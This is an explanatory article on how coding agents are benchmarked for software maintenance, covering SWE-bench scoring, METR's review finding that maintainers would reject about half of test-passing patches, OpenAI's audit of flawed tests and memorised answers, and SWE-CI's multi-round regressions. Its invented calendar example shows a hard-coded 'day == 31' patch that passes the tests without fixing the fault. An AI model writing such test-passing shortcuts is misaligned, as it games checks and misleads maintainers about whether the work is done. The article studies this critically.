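# Evaluating AI coding agents on software maintenance

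## What software maintenance is and how coding agents are scored

Software maintenance means changing software after delivery to fix faults, adapt it to new conditions, improve its structure or prevent later problems. Coding agents now do some of this work. They are language models run inside a program, called a harness, that lets them read files, edit code and execute commands. Developers compare agents mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automated tests that check whether the agent's change works. Passing these tests shows that the requested change works now, but it shows much less about maintainability, which is how easily someone can change the code later without breaking it.

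### Four kinds of maintenance

IEEE's *Software maintenance*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, gives the usual four kinds. A small web shop can illustrate each of them:

- Corrective maintenance repairs a fault that has shown itself. The shop charges sales tax twice on gift cards, and a programmer removes the second charge.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its surroundings change. The payment company retires its old interface, so the shop's code has to call the new one.
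- Perfective maintenance improves a program that already works. A programmer splits a 400-line checkout function into pieces that colleagues can follow. If the behaviour stays exactly as it was, this is refactoring.
- Preventive maintenance repairs a latent fault before it does harm. Order numbers have room for six digits, the shop has reached order 940,000, and a programmer widens the field.

The line between maintenance and new development is unclear. Perfective maintenance has traditionally included features that users ask for. The 2022 edition of the international maintenance standard puts larger additions in a separate category, "additive" maintenance, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024). Some researchers have used "adaptive" to mean adding features, and *Towards Software Analytics* (2019) reports no consensus on how to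 classify changes. Any percentage quoted for maintenance therefore depends on how much new development is counted as maintenance.

The split between repair and improvement is in dispute too. In 1978 Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins surveyed 69 maintenance managers and reported that 17.4% of the work was corrective, 18.2% adaptive and 60.3% perfective. Textbooks were still quoting those numbers more than twenty years later. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, Jin and colleagues, 2003) examined actual changes to the Linux kernel, the GCC compilers and a commercial real-time program. It found that 53.4% of changes were corrective when counted by module and 56.7% when counted by change-log entry. The managers in the older survey had only estimated their figures, and about half said they had reasonably accurate data. The survey asked about hours of effort, while the later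 study counted changes, but Schach and colleagues argue that converting to effort would widen the gap because a corrective change takes more work than a perfective one of similar size. Three programs is a small sample, but the measured figure is probably the better guide for the kind of open-source code that agent benchmarks use.

### What it costs

The usual estimates of maintenance's share of software cost are old, even when they appear in recent papers. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, and *MaintainCoder* (2025) both put it at 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost, and *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) gives a figure of about 90%, but all three took their numbers from earlier literature. Koskinen (2015), in *Software Maintenance Costs*, collected eight such estimates, running from 67% in 1979 to over 90% in 2000, with nothing later. These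 estimates also measure different things, since some divide by total software cost and others by staff time or a company's whole information-systems budget. More recently, the US federal audit office, GAO (2025), found that government agencies typically report spending about 80% of an annual IT budget of more than $100 billion on existing systems, but that covers operating all kinds of IT as well as maintaining it.

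Much of maintenance spending goes to new features. eight2late's *Maintenance matters* (2009) quotes the software engineer Robert Glass, who put maintenance at 60% of software costs on average and enhancement at roughly 60% of maintenance. On those averages, enhancement takes about 36% of all software spending and the rest of maintenance about 24%.

Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), a blog post based on data about IBM mainframe software, disputes the headline number. It puts the average maintenance cost of an application at about 0.81 times its development cost, which would make maintenance some 45% of the combined cost. The blogger attributes the higher folklore figures to survivorship bias. Most applications are retired early and cost little to maintain, while the few that last cost a great deal and make up most of the software being maintained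 at any moment. By the same calculation, about 79% of the applications in maintenance at a given time will cost more to maintain than they cost to build. The post suggests that industry probably saves money by neglecting maintainability, since most software isn't used long enough to recoup the investment. This is a serious objection to worrying about the maintainability of agents' code in general, but it is weaker for widely used libraries that have already lasted a decade or more.

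### Technical debt and how to look for it

Technical debt is the extra future work created when a change meets an immediate need in a way that makes later changes harder. Suppose the web shop's programmer has to fix the gift-card tax by Friday. She adds a special case to the checkout code and copies it into the invoice and refund code. Customers now pay the right amount, but whoever next changes the tax rules must find and edit all three copies.

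Pressure to take on such debt existed long before agents. The IEEE Computer Society observes that organisations can see maintenance as a large expense with no clear, quantifiable benefit, so they often prioritise new features over refactoring and security work.

In twenty years of research on how programs change, Meir Lehman and others formulated eight laws of software evolution. According to one, software grows more complex as it evolves unless someone works to keep it simple. According to another, its quality will appear to decline unless people maintain it rigorously and adapt it to changes around it. Both laws are conditional, so neither implies that decay is inevitable. The evidence is also weaker than one would expect for a law. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that Lehman gave no data for or against the law of declining quality in his 1997 formulation, that Eick and colleagues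 found mixed evidence in one change history spanning more than fifteen years, and that a later systematic review found uneven support across systems.

An easy way to look for technical debt is to measure the code without running it. Research on agents often uses three of these static measures.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code it equals the number of decision points plus one, so a function with no branches scores 1 and a function with two separate "if" statements scores 3. More paths mean more cases for a reader to keep in mind and a tester to cover.

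The maintainability index folds several counts into one number, with higher values meaning code that should be easier to maintain. A common version is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(L),

where G is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is Halstead volume, a measure of size that depends on how many operators and operands the code contains. Length dominates. Doubling the number of lines costs about 11 points before any change in V, while one extra path costs 0.23.

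Static-analysis warnings come from tools such as Pylint, which scans Python code for poor names, overlong lines and suspicious constructions.

All of these are indirect signs. A short function with a perfect Pylint score can still rest on an assumption that a later requirement will break. *MaintainCoder* similarly argues that static measures miss how well code holds up when requirements change.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

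The best-known scores for coding agents involve none of these measures. They come from SWE-bench and its descendants, and they depend entirely on tests.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

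An invented example shows what happens to an agent's answer. A calendar library contains this function:

```python
def events_in_month(events, first, last):
    return [e for e in events if first <= e.date < last]
```

A user files an issue: "My event on 31 January is missing from the January view." The library passes 1 January as `first` and 31 January as `last`, so the strict `<` excludes 31 January.

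1. The agent receives the issue text and the whole codebase as it stood before the human fix. It does not see the tests that came with that fix.
2. It edits the code, and the evaluators save its edits as a patch.
3. The scoring program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the starting code.
4. It runs the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the change and must pass after it. In this case there is one: an event on 31 January appears in the January view.
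5. It runs the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and must still pass. In this case there are two: an event on 15 January appears, and an event on 1 February stays out.
6. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. The share of tasks an agent resolves is its resolve rate.

Three possible patches, each replacing the condition in the second line, would fare like this:

| New condition | 31 January appears | 15 January appears | 1 February stays out | Result |
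|---|---|---|---|---|
| `first <= e.date <= last` | pass | pass | pass | resolved |
| `first <= e.date` | pass | pass | fail | not resolved |
| `first <= e.date < last or e.date.day == 31` | pass | pass | pass | resolved |

The middle patch causes a regression, which means it breaks something that worked before, and a pass-to-pass test catches it. The last patch earns the same credit as the correct fix, even though events on 30 April are still missing and an event on 31 March now appears in every month's view.

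Real tasks have more tests than this. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task that check earlier behaviour, so SWE-bench does penalise many regressions, but 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The scoring also leaves out much of each project's test suite. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked, uses only the tests in files that the human fix touched. It cites Wang and colleagues, who ran the full suites and found regressions that the official scoring had missed.

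Scores have risen sharply. In 2023, Claude 2 had the best result in the original paper's main test, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. It wrote each patch from a selection of retrieved files, without an agent harness. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 74.4% on the Verified subset. Scores also depend partly on the harness. Brand and Denain note that a custom one raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

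### Bug fixes and new features

SWE-bench does cover maintenance, since the large majority of its tasks ask for something other than a feature. Brand and Denain, drawing on an analysis by Amazon, report that SWE-bench Verified consists of 87% bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% refactorings. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts feature requests higher, at 18–22% of SWE-bench.

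SWE-bench covers a narrow range of maintenance. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Every task must also have a test that fails before the change and passes after it, which normally excludes pure refactoring because refactoring leaves behaviour unchanged. A preventive fix is included only if someone filed an issue about the fault before it caused trouble.

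FeatureBench uses the same scoring rule but tests agents on building new features. Zhou and colleagues start with a working project and run its tests while recording which functions call which. They use that record to find the code behind one feature and remove it, leaving the code that other features need. They then check that the removed feature's tests fail and that the other tests still pass. The agent receives a description of the missing feature, including the exact names and inputs its functions must have, and writes the feature back into the project or, in a harder version, builds it from scratch. The 200 tasks come from 24 Python projects, and each requires more than 100 lines of code, while the human fixes in SWE-bench edit an average of 33 lines.

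In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 11.0% of the FeatureBench tasks in the Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 12.5% in OpenAI's Codex. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on repair tasks, at 74.4%, which conflicts with the idea that agents are good at building and bad at repair. The gap does not show that agents are better at repair, because the FeatureBench tasks are several times larger, and a change of 100 lines offers many more chances to fail a test than a change of 30.

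### Where a preference for new output can enter

An evaluation can favour new output through the tasks it selects, through the results it scores, or through how long it follows the code.

Task selection is the easiest of these to inspect. FeatureBench consists of new construction by design, while SWE-bench is mostly repair. Large-scale adaptive work is harder to find in either, such as updating every driver that uses an internal Linux kernel interface when that interface changes. Shape of Code's *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026) describes a comparison by Yang, Liu and colleagues between coding agents and Coccinelle, a tool made for these mass edits. The agents, running on models that included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not do very well, and the blogger suspects that the models' training data contained few examples of such work.

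A benchmark can consist entirely of maintenance tasks and still score only whether patches pass the tests. In the calendar example, both the sound patch and the `day == 31` patch count as resolved, and the score ignores readability, duplication and complexity. A project's maintainers might well merge the sound patch and reject the other, and researchers have since asked maintainers to review patches that passed. The choice of what to count also matters for failures. *Everything but the Software* uses "regression" only for behaviour that used to work, is still required, and now fails. An agent that never built a feature has not regressed, and one that broke a feature once and left it broken for four steps has caused only one regression.

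The remaining difference is time. SWE-bench and FeatureBench are one-off evaluations: the agent makes a single change to code that human developers wrote, the tests run, and the evaluators discard the result. The next task starts from human code again, so an agent never has to work on top of its own shortcuts. Chen and colleagues argue that a brittle fix can be told apart from a clean one only when the code has to change again. Their benchmark is a sequential evaluation, in which each change starts from the code left by the agent's earlier changes. If the second task in such an evaluation were to add a quarterly view to the calendar library by reusing `events_in_month`, the agent that had written `day == 31` would find events from the wrong quarter in its results and have to work out why.

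## Project maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench Verified

A patch like the `day == 31` one in the calendar example gets full credit on SWE-bench, although a careful maintainer would send it back. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026) examines how common such patches are. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, showed AI patches to maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their judgements.

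### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing framework). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models passed about the same share of those 95 as of the full set, so those tasks don't look unusually hard or easy.

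The patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI, which used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the older version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR reports 296 AI patches in total. Its breakdown by model adds up to 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 are apparently failing patches that the maintainers reviewed in a side check.

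METR loaded each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub in the usual way. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and they estimated how far it had got towards something they could merge. For a rejection they gave one of three reasons:

- Core functionality: the patch does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
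- Breaks other code: the patch damages something unrelated.
- Code quality: the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The setting differed from everyday review in two ways. Projects normally run tests and style checkers automatically on every pull request, but METR could not keep these running on such old code. The maintainers had to judge each patch by reading it, knowing only that it had passed a set of tests. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

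Several models had attempted each issue, so a maintainer could review more than one patch for the same issue. METR checked whether this made the reviews harsher or more lenient over time and found no sign of either.

### The human baseline and the size of the gap

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides every model's result by it. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model scores 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. Test scores don't need this adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

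After this normalisation, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge scores (standard error 2.7), down from 34.9 points before it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or about 33% after normalisation. Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the model patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

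METR treats the 68% as exact in its error estimates, although it rests on only 47 patches. A simple binomial calculation gives a 95% range of about 55% to 81% for the true rate, which would put the normalised gap between about 16 and 30 points. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also remained when METR used a looser criterion, counting a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. Scores were again roughly half the test-based scores.

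The agents may be capable of better work than the gap suggests. Each had a single attempt, while the human patches were finished versions, and human contributors usually revise their work after reviewers comment. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards. It claims only that readers who take a 60% score to mean the agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues will overestimate how useful the agent is without human feedback.

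### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by merge decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
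| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

These horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short and the fitted curves extend beyond the data. METR is confident in the large difference between the two columns, but not in any individual figure.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 gained few additional merges, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet would have failed the tests, the maintainers now objected only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests barely measure, and it passed on 63 tasks compared with 60 for Opus 4. GPT-5 almost matched Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, but METR judged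 it substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

METR's breakdown lists one primary reason for each rejection, so a patch that is both buggy and badly written may be counted only under functionality. The share of patches with quality problems could therefore be higher than the breakdown shows.

Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, was less worried about the results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He took the fact that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code as a sign that passing patches do work for the project. He also considers code style partly a matter of opinion. The rarity of breakage suggests that the pass-to-pass tests, which exist to catch it, are working. His point about style is weaker, because the same four maintainers judged the human patches by the same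 opinions and accepted them much more often.

### Whether the gap is widening

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge scores, which would mean that the benchmark is becoming more misleading. But the standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, and the gap may not be widening.

The estimate also depends heavily on what goes into it:

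| Patches counted | Average gap in points (standard error) | Yearly widening in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

METR left GPT-5 out of one version of the analysis because it was the only one of the five models that did not lead the field at its release. Excluding it cuts the trend by more than half. In scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers, the gap appears to have narrowed. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation between projects may come from the reviewers.

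Before normalisation the trend looks clearer, at 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6. But these reviewers accepted only 68% of human patches, so merge scores have less room to rise than test scores, and would rise more slowly even if agents were approaching the human level equally fast on both measures. METR calls its evidence on the trend suggestive, but with only five data points it may be weaker than that.

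### What a merge decision measures

The maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Most of these disagreements seem to have been small. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, with around 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR concludes that reviewers differ in how much polish they require before accepting a patch.

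The meaning of the normalised scores depends on the cause of that disagreement. If reviewers reject about a third of good patches more or less at random, dividing by 68% recovers the share of AI patches that are good enough. If they instead apply a stricter standard than their projects did years ago, the normalised score compares agents' patches with what the projects used to accept. METR acknowledges that the reviewers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, and they may have guessed from the style which patches came from a model. Either would make the gap look larger than it is.

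Even imperfect blinding is an advantage over merge rates from ordinary projects, where reviewers usually know who submitted the patch. *Merged, Not Measured*, a 2026 study of performance fixes by agents, cites an older analysis of 659,501 pull requests, in which a contributor's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the odds of acceptance more than including tests did. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-value AI output. The maintainers gave no reason for flagging most of them, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated.

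Reviewers don't always reject a pull request when they know AI was involved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said the effort they put into reviewing an AI pull request depends on whether it has a limited scope and a rationale grounded in the project, whether its author responds to comments, and whether someone will maintain the code after it is merged. METR's maintainers could judge the scope, but they had no author to respond to their comments and nobody to take responsibility for the code afterwards.

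Rejections in live projects are an equally poor guide to what agents can do. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 717 agent pull requests by hand and concludes that merge outcomes depend on both an agent's ability and a project's way of working. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. For instance, a project may close a request because someone else has already fixed the bug.

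A merge decision is a broader but noisier measure than a test result. Maintainers consider whether a patch is readable, fits the project and is likely to cause trouble later, but they can only guess about that last point because nobody has had to change the code again yet.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

Two weeks before METR published, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released in August 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models were trained on some of the answers.

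For the tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demand particular implementation details. One task for Pylint has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails.
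- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One human fix to the mathematics library SymPy settled three issues at once. The agent sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% have assorted other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed even if every other task is sound. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, had put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

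OpenAI noticed the training problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which is not specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement.

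Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are, while memorised answers make them look better. METR studied a different problem, which is that the tests accept patches a maintainer would refuse.

The audit casts some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If strict tests rejected many good patches, the true merge rate would be higher and the gap smaller. METR checked 31 failing patches and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues, but the patches were not a random sample, so this is weak evidence. The audit's finding and METR's can still both be true, because a flawed test only matters when the agent's patch is otherwise right, and many patches on hard tasks are wrong anyway. The comparison among passing patches, 39% against 68%, does not depend on this assumption.

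Memorisation could also have raised the merge scores, because a model that recalls the human fix will produce a patch close to the one the project already accepted.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewing engineers most often chose the label for tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. METR's maintainers had caught this fault, among others, by reading the code.

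### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and as of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research posts, included no repeat of the review. Stronger models were already available when the study came out. Joel Becker, one of its authors, expects the gap to close quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that even a tenfold shortfall does not last long when capabilities double every three to six months.

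The closest thing to a follow-up is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses any blocking condition scores zero. The other conditions, such as readability, add to the score of a patch that meets all the blocking ones. Ordinary tests check some of the conditions, and a language model reads the patch to check others. FrontierCode also grades the tests that agents write, which METR had told its reviewers to ignore. An agent's new tests must fail on the original code, because a test that already passes there doesn't show that the patch works.

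In one task, this catches a problem that a normal test would miss. The agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The maintainer's criteria make this a blocker. The output is the same today, but if a later programmer changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file.

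In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. By late October the benchmark had a harder second version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. The same three scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6% on the previous version. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of attempts that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores. The scores are weak evidence of whether METR's gap has closed, because the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance instead of reviewing each patch, and Cognition picked difficult tasks.

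FrontierCode supports METR's finding about human patches. In 80% of the tasks in its second version, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle errors in the original. One error was a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

Maintainers' accounts from late 2026 differ on the quality of AI contributions. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. Lamb (2026), who helps run the database project Apache DataFusion, is less positive in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. He still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats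 a symptom and leaves the cause. The project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, more than its reviewers could handle with their old level of care, so they changed how they review. METR had warned that maintainers' standards might shift as agents write more of the code, which would make a merge in 2026 hard to compare with one from a few years earlier.

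## SWE-CI: following a codebase through months of changes

METR's maintainers could only guess whether a patch would cause trouble later. In SWE-CI, agents work on the same code for up to 20 rounds, so they have to deal with the effects of their earlier changes. Chen and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, tested 20 models this way, and most of them broke working behaviour at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks. This is good evidence that the agents had trouble keeping old behaviour intact, but weaker evidence that their code became harder to maintain, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

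### From project histories to 100 tasks

Each task consists of two versions of a real Python project. The agent starts from the earlier version and has to make it pass the tests of the later one, called the target.

Chen and colleagues searched all Python repositories on GitHub for such pairs. They kept the 4,923 projects that had at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars, a test suite, files listing their dependencies (the outside libraries they need) and a permissive licence. In each project's history, they found stretches in which the dependencies stayed the same and paired the first and last commits (saved sets of changes) of each stretch. They then dropped pairs with fewer than 1,000 changed lines, which left 8,311 pairs.

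The researchers could build a working environment and run the target's tests for only 1,458 of these pairs. They then ran the same tests on the earlier version and discarded a pair if the tests would not start or if the target did not pass at least five more tests than the earlier version. From the remaining 137 pairs, they chose the 100 with the longest time spans and the most commits.

The 100 tasks come from 68 repositories and cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits each. In each task, human developers changed at least 500 lines of source code, not counting tests. Chen and colleagues note on the dataset's page that the 233 days refer to the project's history, not to how long an agent runs. Agents get the starting code and the target's tests, and work out their own changes to make the code pass rather than replaying the commits.

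These filters narrow the kinds of maintenance in the benchmark. The dependencies never change, so no task involves moving a project to a new version of a library, a common form of adaptive maintenance. As in SWE-bench, requiring newly passing tests excludes pure refactoring. Most of the remaining tasks add or change behaviour, so SWE-CI is closer to feature development than its emphasis on maintenance suggests.

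### The Architect and the Programmer

Two agents share the work, in a loop modelled on continuous integration, the practice of making small changes and testing each one automatically:

1. An external program runs the target's tests on the current code.
2. The Architect reads the failures, the tests and the source code, and writes a document with one to five requirements. Each one names the place in the code, describes the problem and the expected behaviour, and explains how to tell whether the change worked.
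3. The Programmer reads the document and edits the code.
4. The external program runs the tests again. The loop ends when they all pass or after 20 rounds.

The Architect must leave the implementation to the Programmer. It must rank requirements by how much they help failing tests pass. When requirements have similar benefits, it should first choose those that fix errors preventing tests from running, and prefer fixes to shared, low-level code over fixes for special cases.

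Suppose the target version of the calendar library has a new `quarters` module, and 40 tests cannot start because the current code doesn't have it yet. The Architect would probably request the module in the first round and leave a single failing test about leap years for later.

Both agents can read all the tests, but neither may run or edit them. The Programmer's instructions also forbid changes that the requirements don't call for. By default, the same model is used for both agents, with a harness called iFlow CLI.

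### Normalised change and EvoScore

SWE-bench gives no credit for a task that is 90% finished. SWE-CI measures partial progress after each round with what Chen and colleagues call the normalised change. If *s* is the number of the target's tests that the starting code passes, *t* the number that the target passes, and *n* the number that the agent's code passes now, then

a = (n − s) / (t − s) if n ≥ s,

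a = (n − s) / s if n < s.

The result always lies between −1, when every test that passed at the start now fails, and 1, when the agent has closed the whole gap. For a project that starts with 150 passing tests and has a target of 200, some possible results are:

| Tests passing now | Normalised change |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 |
| 180 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 0 |
| 135 | −0.1 |

Passing 15 more tests than at the starting point would add 0.3, while passing 15 fewer would subtract only 0.1. Falling below the starting point therefore counts for less in a project that already passes many tests and has few left to gain.

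The measure also counts only the net change in passing tests. An agent whose code passes 180 tests may have fixed 30 failing tests and broken none, or fixed all 50 and broken 20 that used to pass. Both results score 0.6, although the second would worry a maintainer much more.

EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the normalised changes after each of *N* rounds (so the last is round *N*), then

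EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

With γ = 1, every round counts equally, and with a larger γ, later rounds count more. Chen and colleagues reason that an agent writing clean code will do better in later rounds, even if it starts more slowly.

Two invented agents show how much γ matters:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
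| Agent X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Agent Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With γ = 2 the three rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8. X's score is (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.5) / 14 = 0.54, and Y's is (2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.7) / 14 = 0.59.

The formula rewards Y whether it spent the first round building something that made the next two easier or was simply slower. In a run of 20 rounds with γ = 2, the last three rounds carry seven-eighths of the weight, so the score mostly reflects how complete the code was at the end.

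### How the models scored

Chen and colleagues published their first results in March 2026, for 18 models from eight providers, and later extended them to 20 models. Each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were markedly larger among models released in 2026. The Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 also did well.

Most models finished fewer than half of the tasks. Giving them more rounds didn't help much. Weaker models tended to use up all 20 rounds with tests still failing, while stronger ones finished early.

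The rankings changed with γ. As later rounds gained weight, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models moved up, Kimi and GLM models moved down, and Qwen, Doubao and Claude models stayed about where they were. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how much providers value maintainability, and suspect that it comes from differences in training. But as the X and Y example shows, the timing of a model's gains could also explain the shifts. A model that reaches its ceiling in the third round will lose ground to one that reaches a similar ceiling in the tenth, whatever the quality of their code.

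All of these models are now well behind the best available. The benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks, and its developers have released runs by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses those runs to study regressions but does not report EvoScores.

Scores on one-off tasks have since risen a lot. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks new models, recorded 97% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, up from 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Given the trend across each provider's models, current models would probably do better on SWE-CI too. It is less clear whether they would also cause fewer regressions, since a model can finish more tasks and still break working code.

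### Regressions

The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which a model never breaks a test that had passed. It was below 0.25 for most models and above 0.5 for only two, both Claude Opus models.

This measure is strict because a single broken test in any round means the task no longer counts as regression-free, even if the agent repairs it in the next round. Chen and colleagues stress that a regression need not be permanent. The measure also depends on how many rounds a model uses. An agent with a 93% chance of avoiding a regression in each round would get through 20 rounds without one about 23% of the time, and through five rounds about 70% of the time. Since the stronger models finish in fewer rounds, some of their advantage may come from having fewer chances to break something.

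Jiang and colleagues collected 453 versions of the code, from runs by six models, in which an agent had broken tests that it later got working again. Two of their examples show what such a regression looks like:

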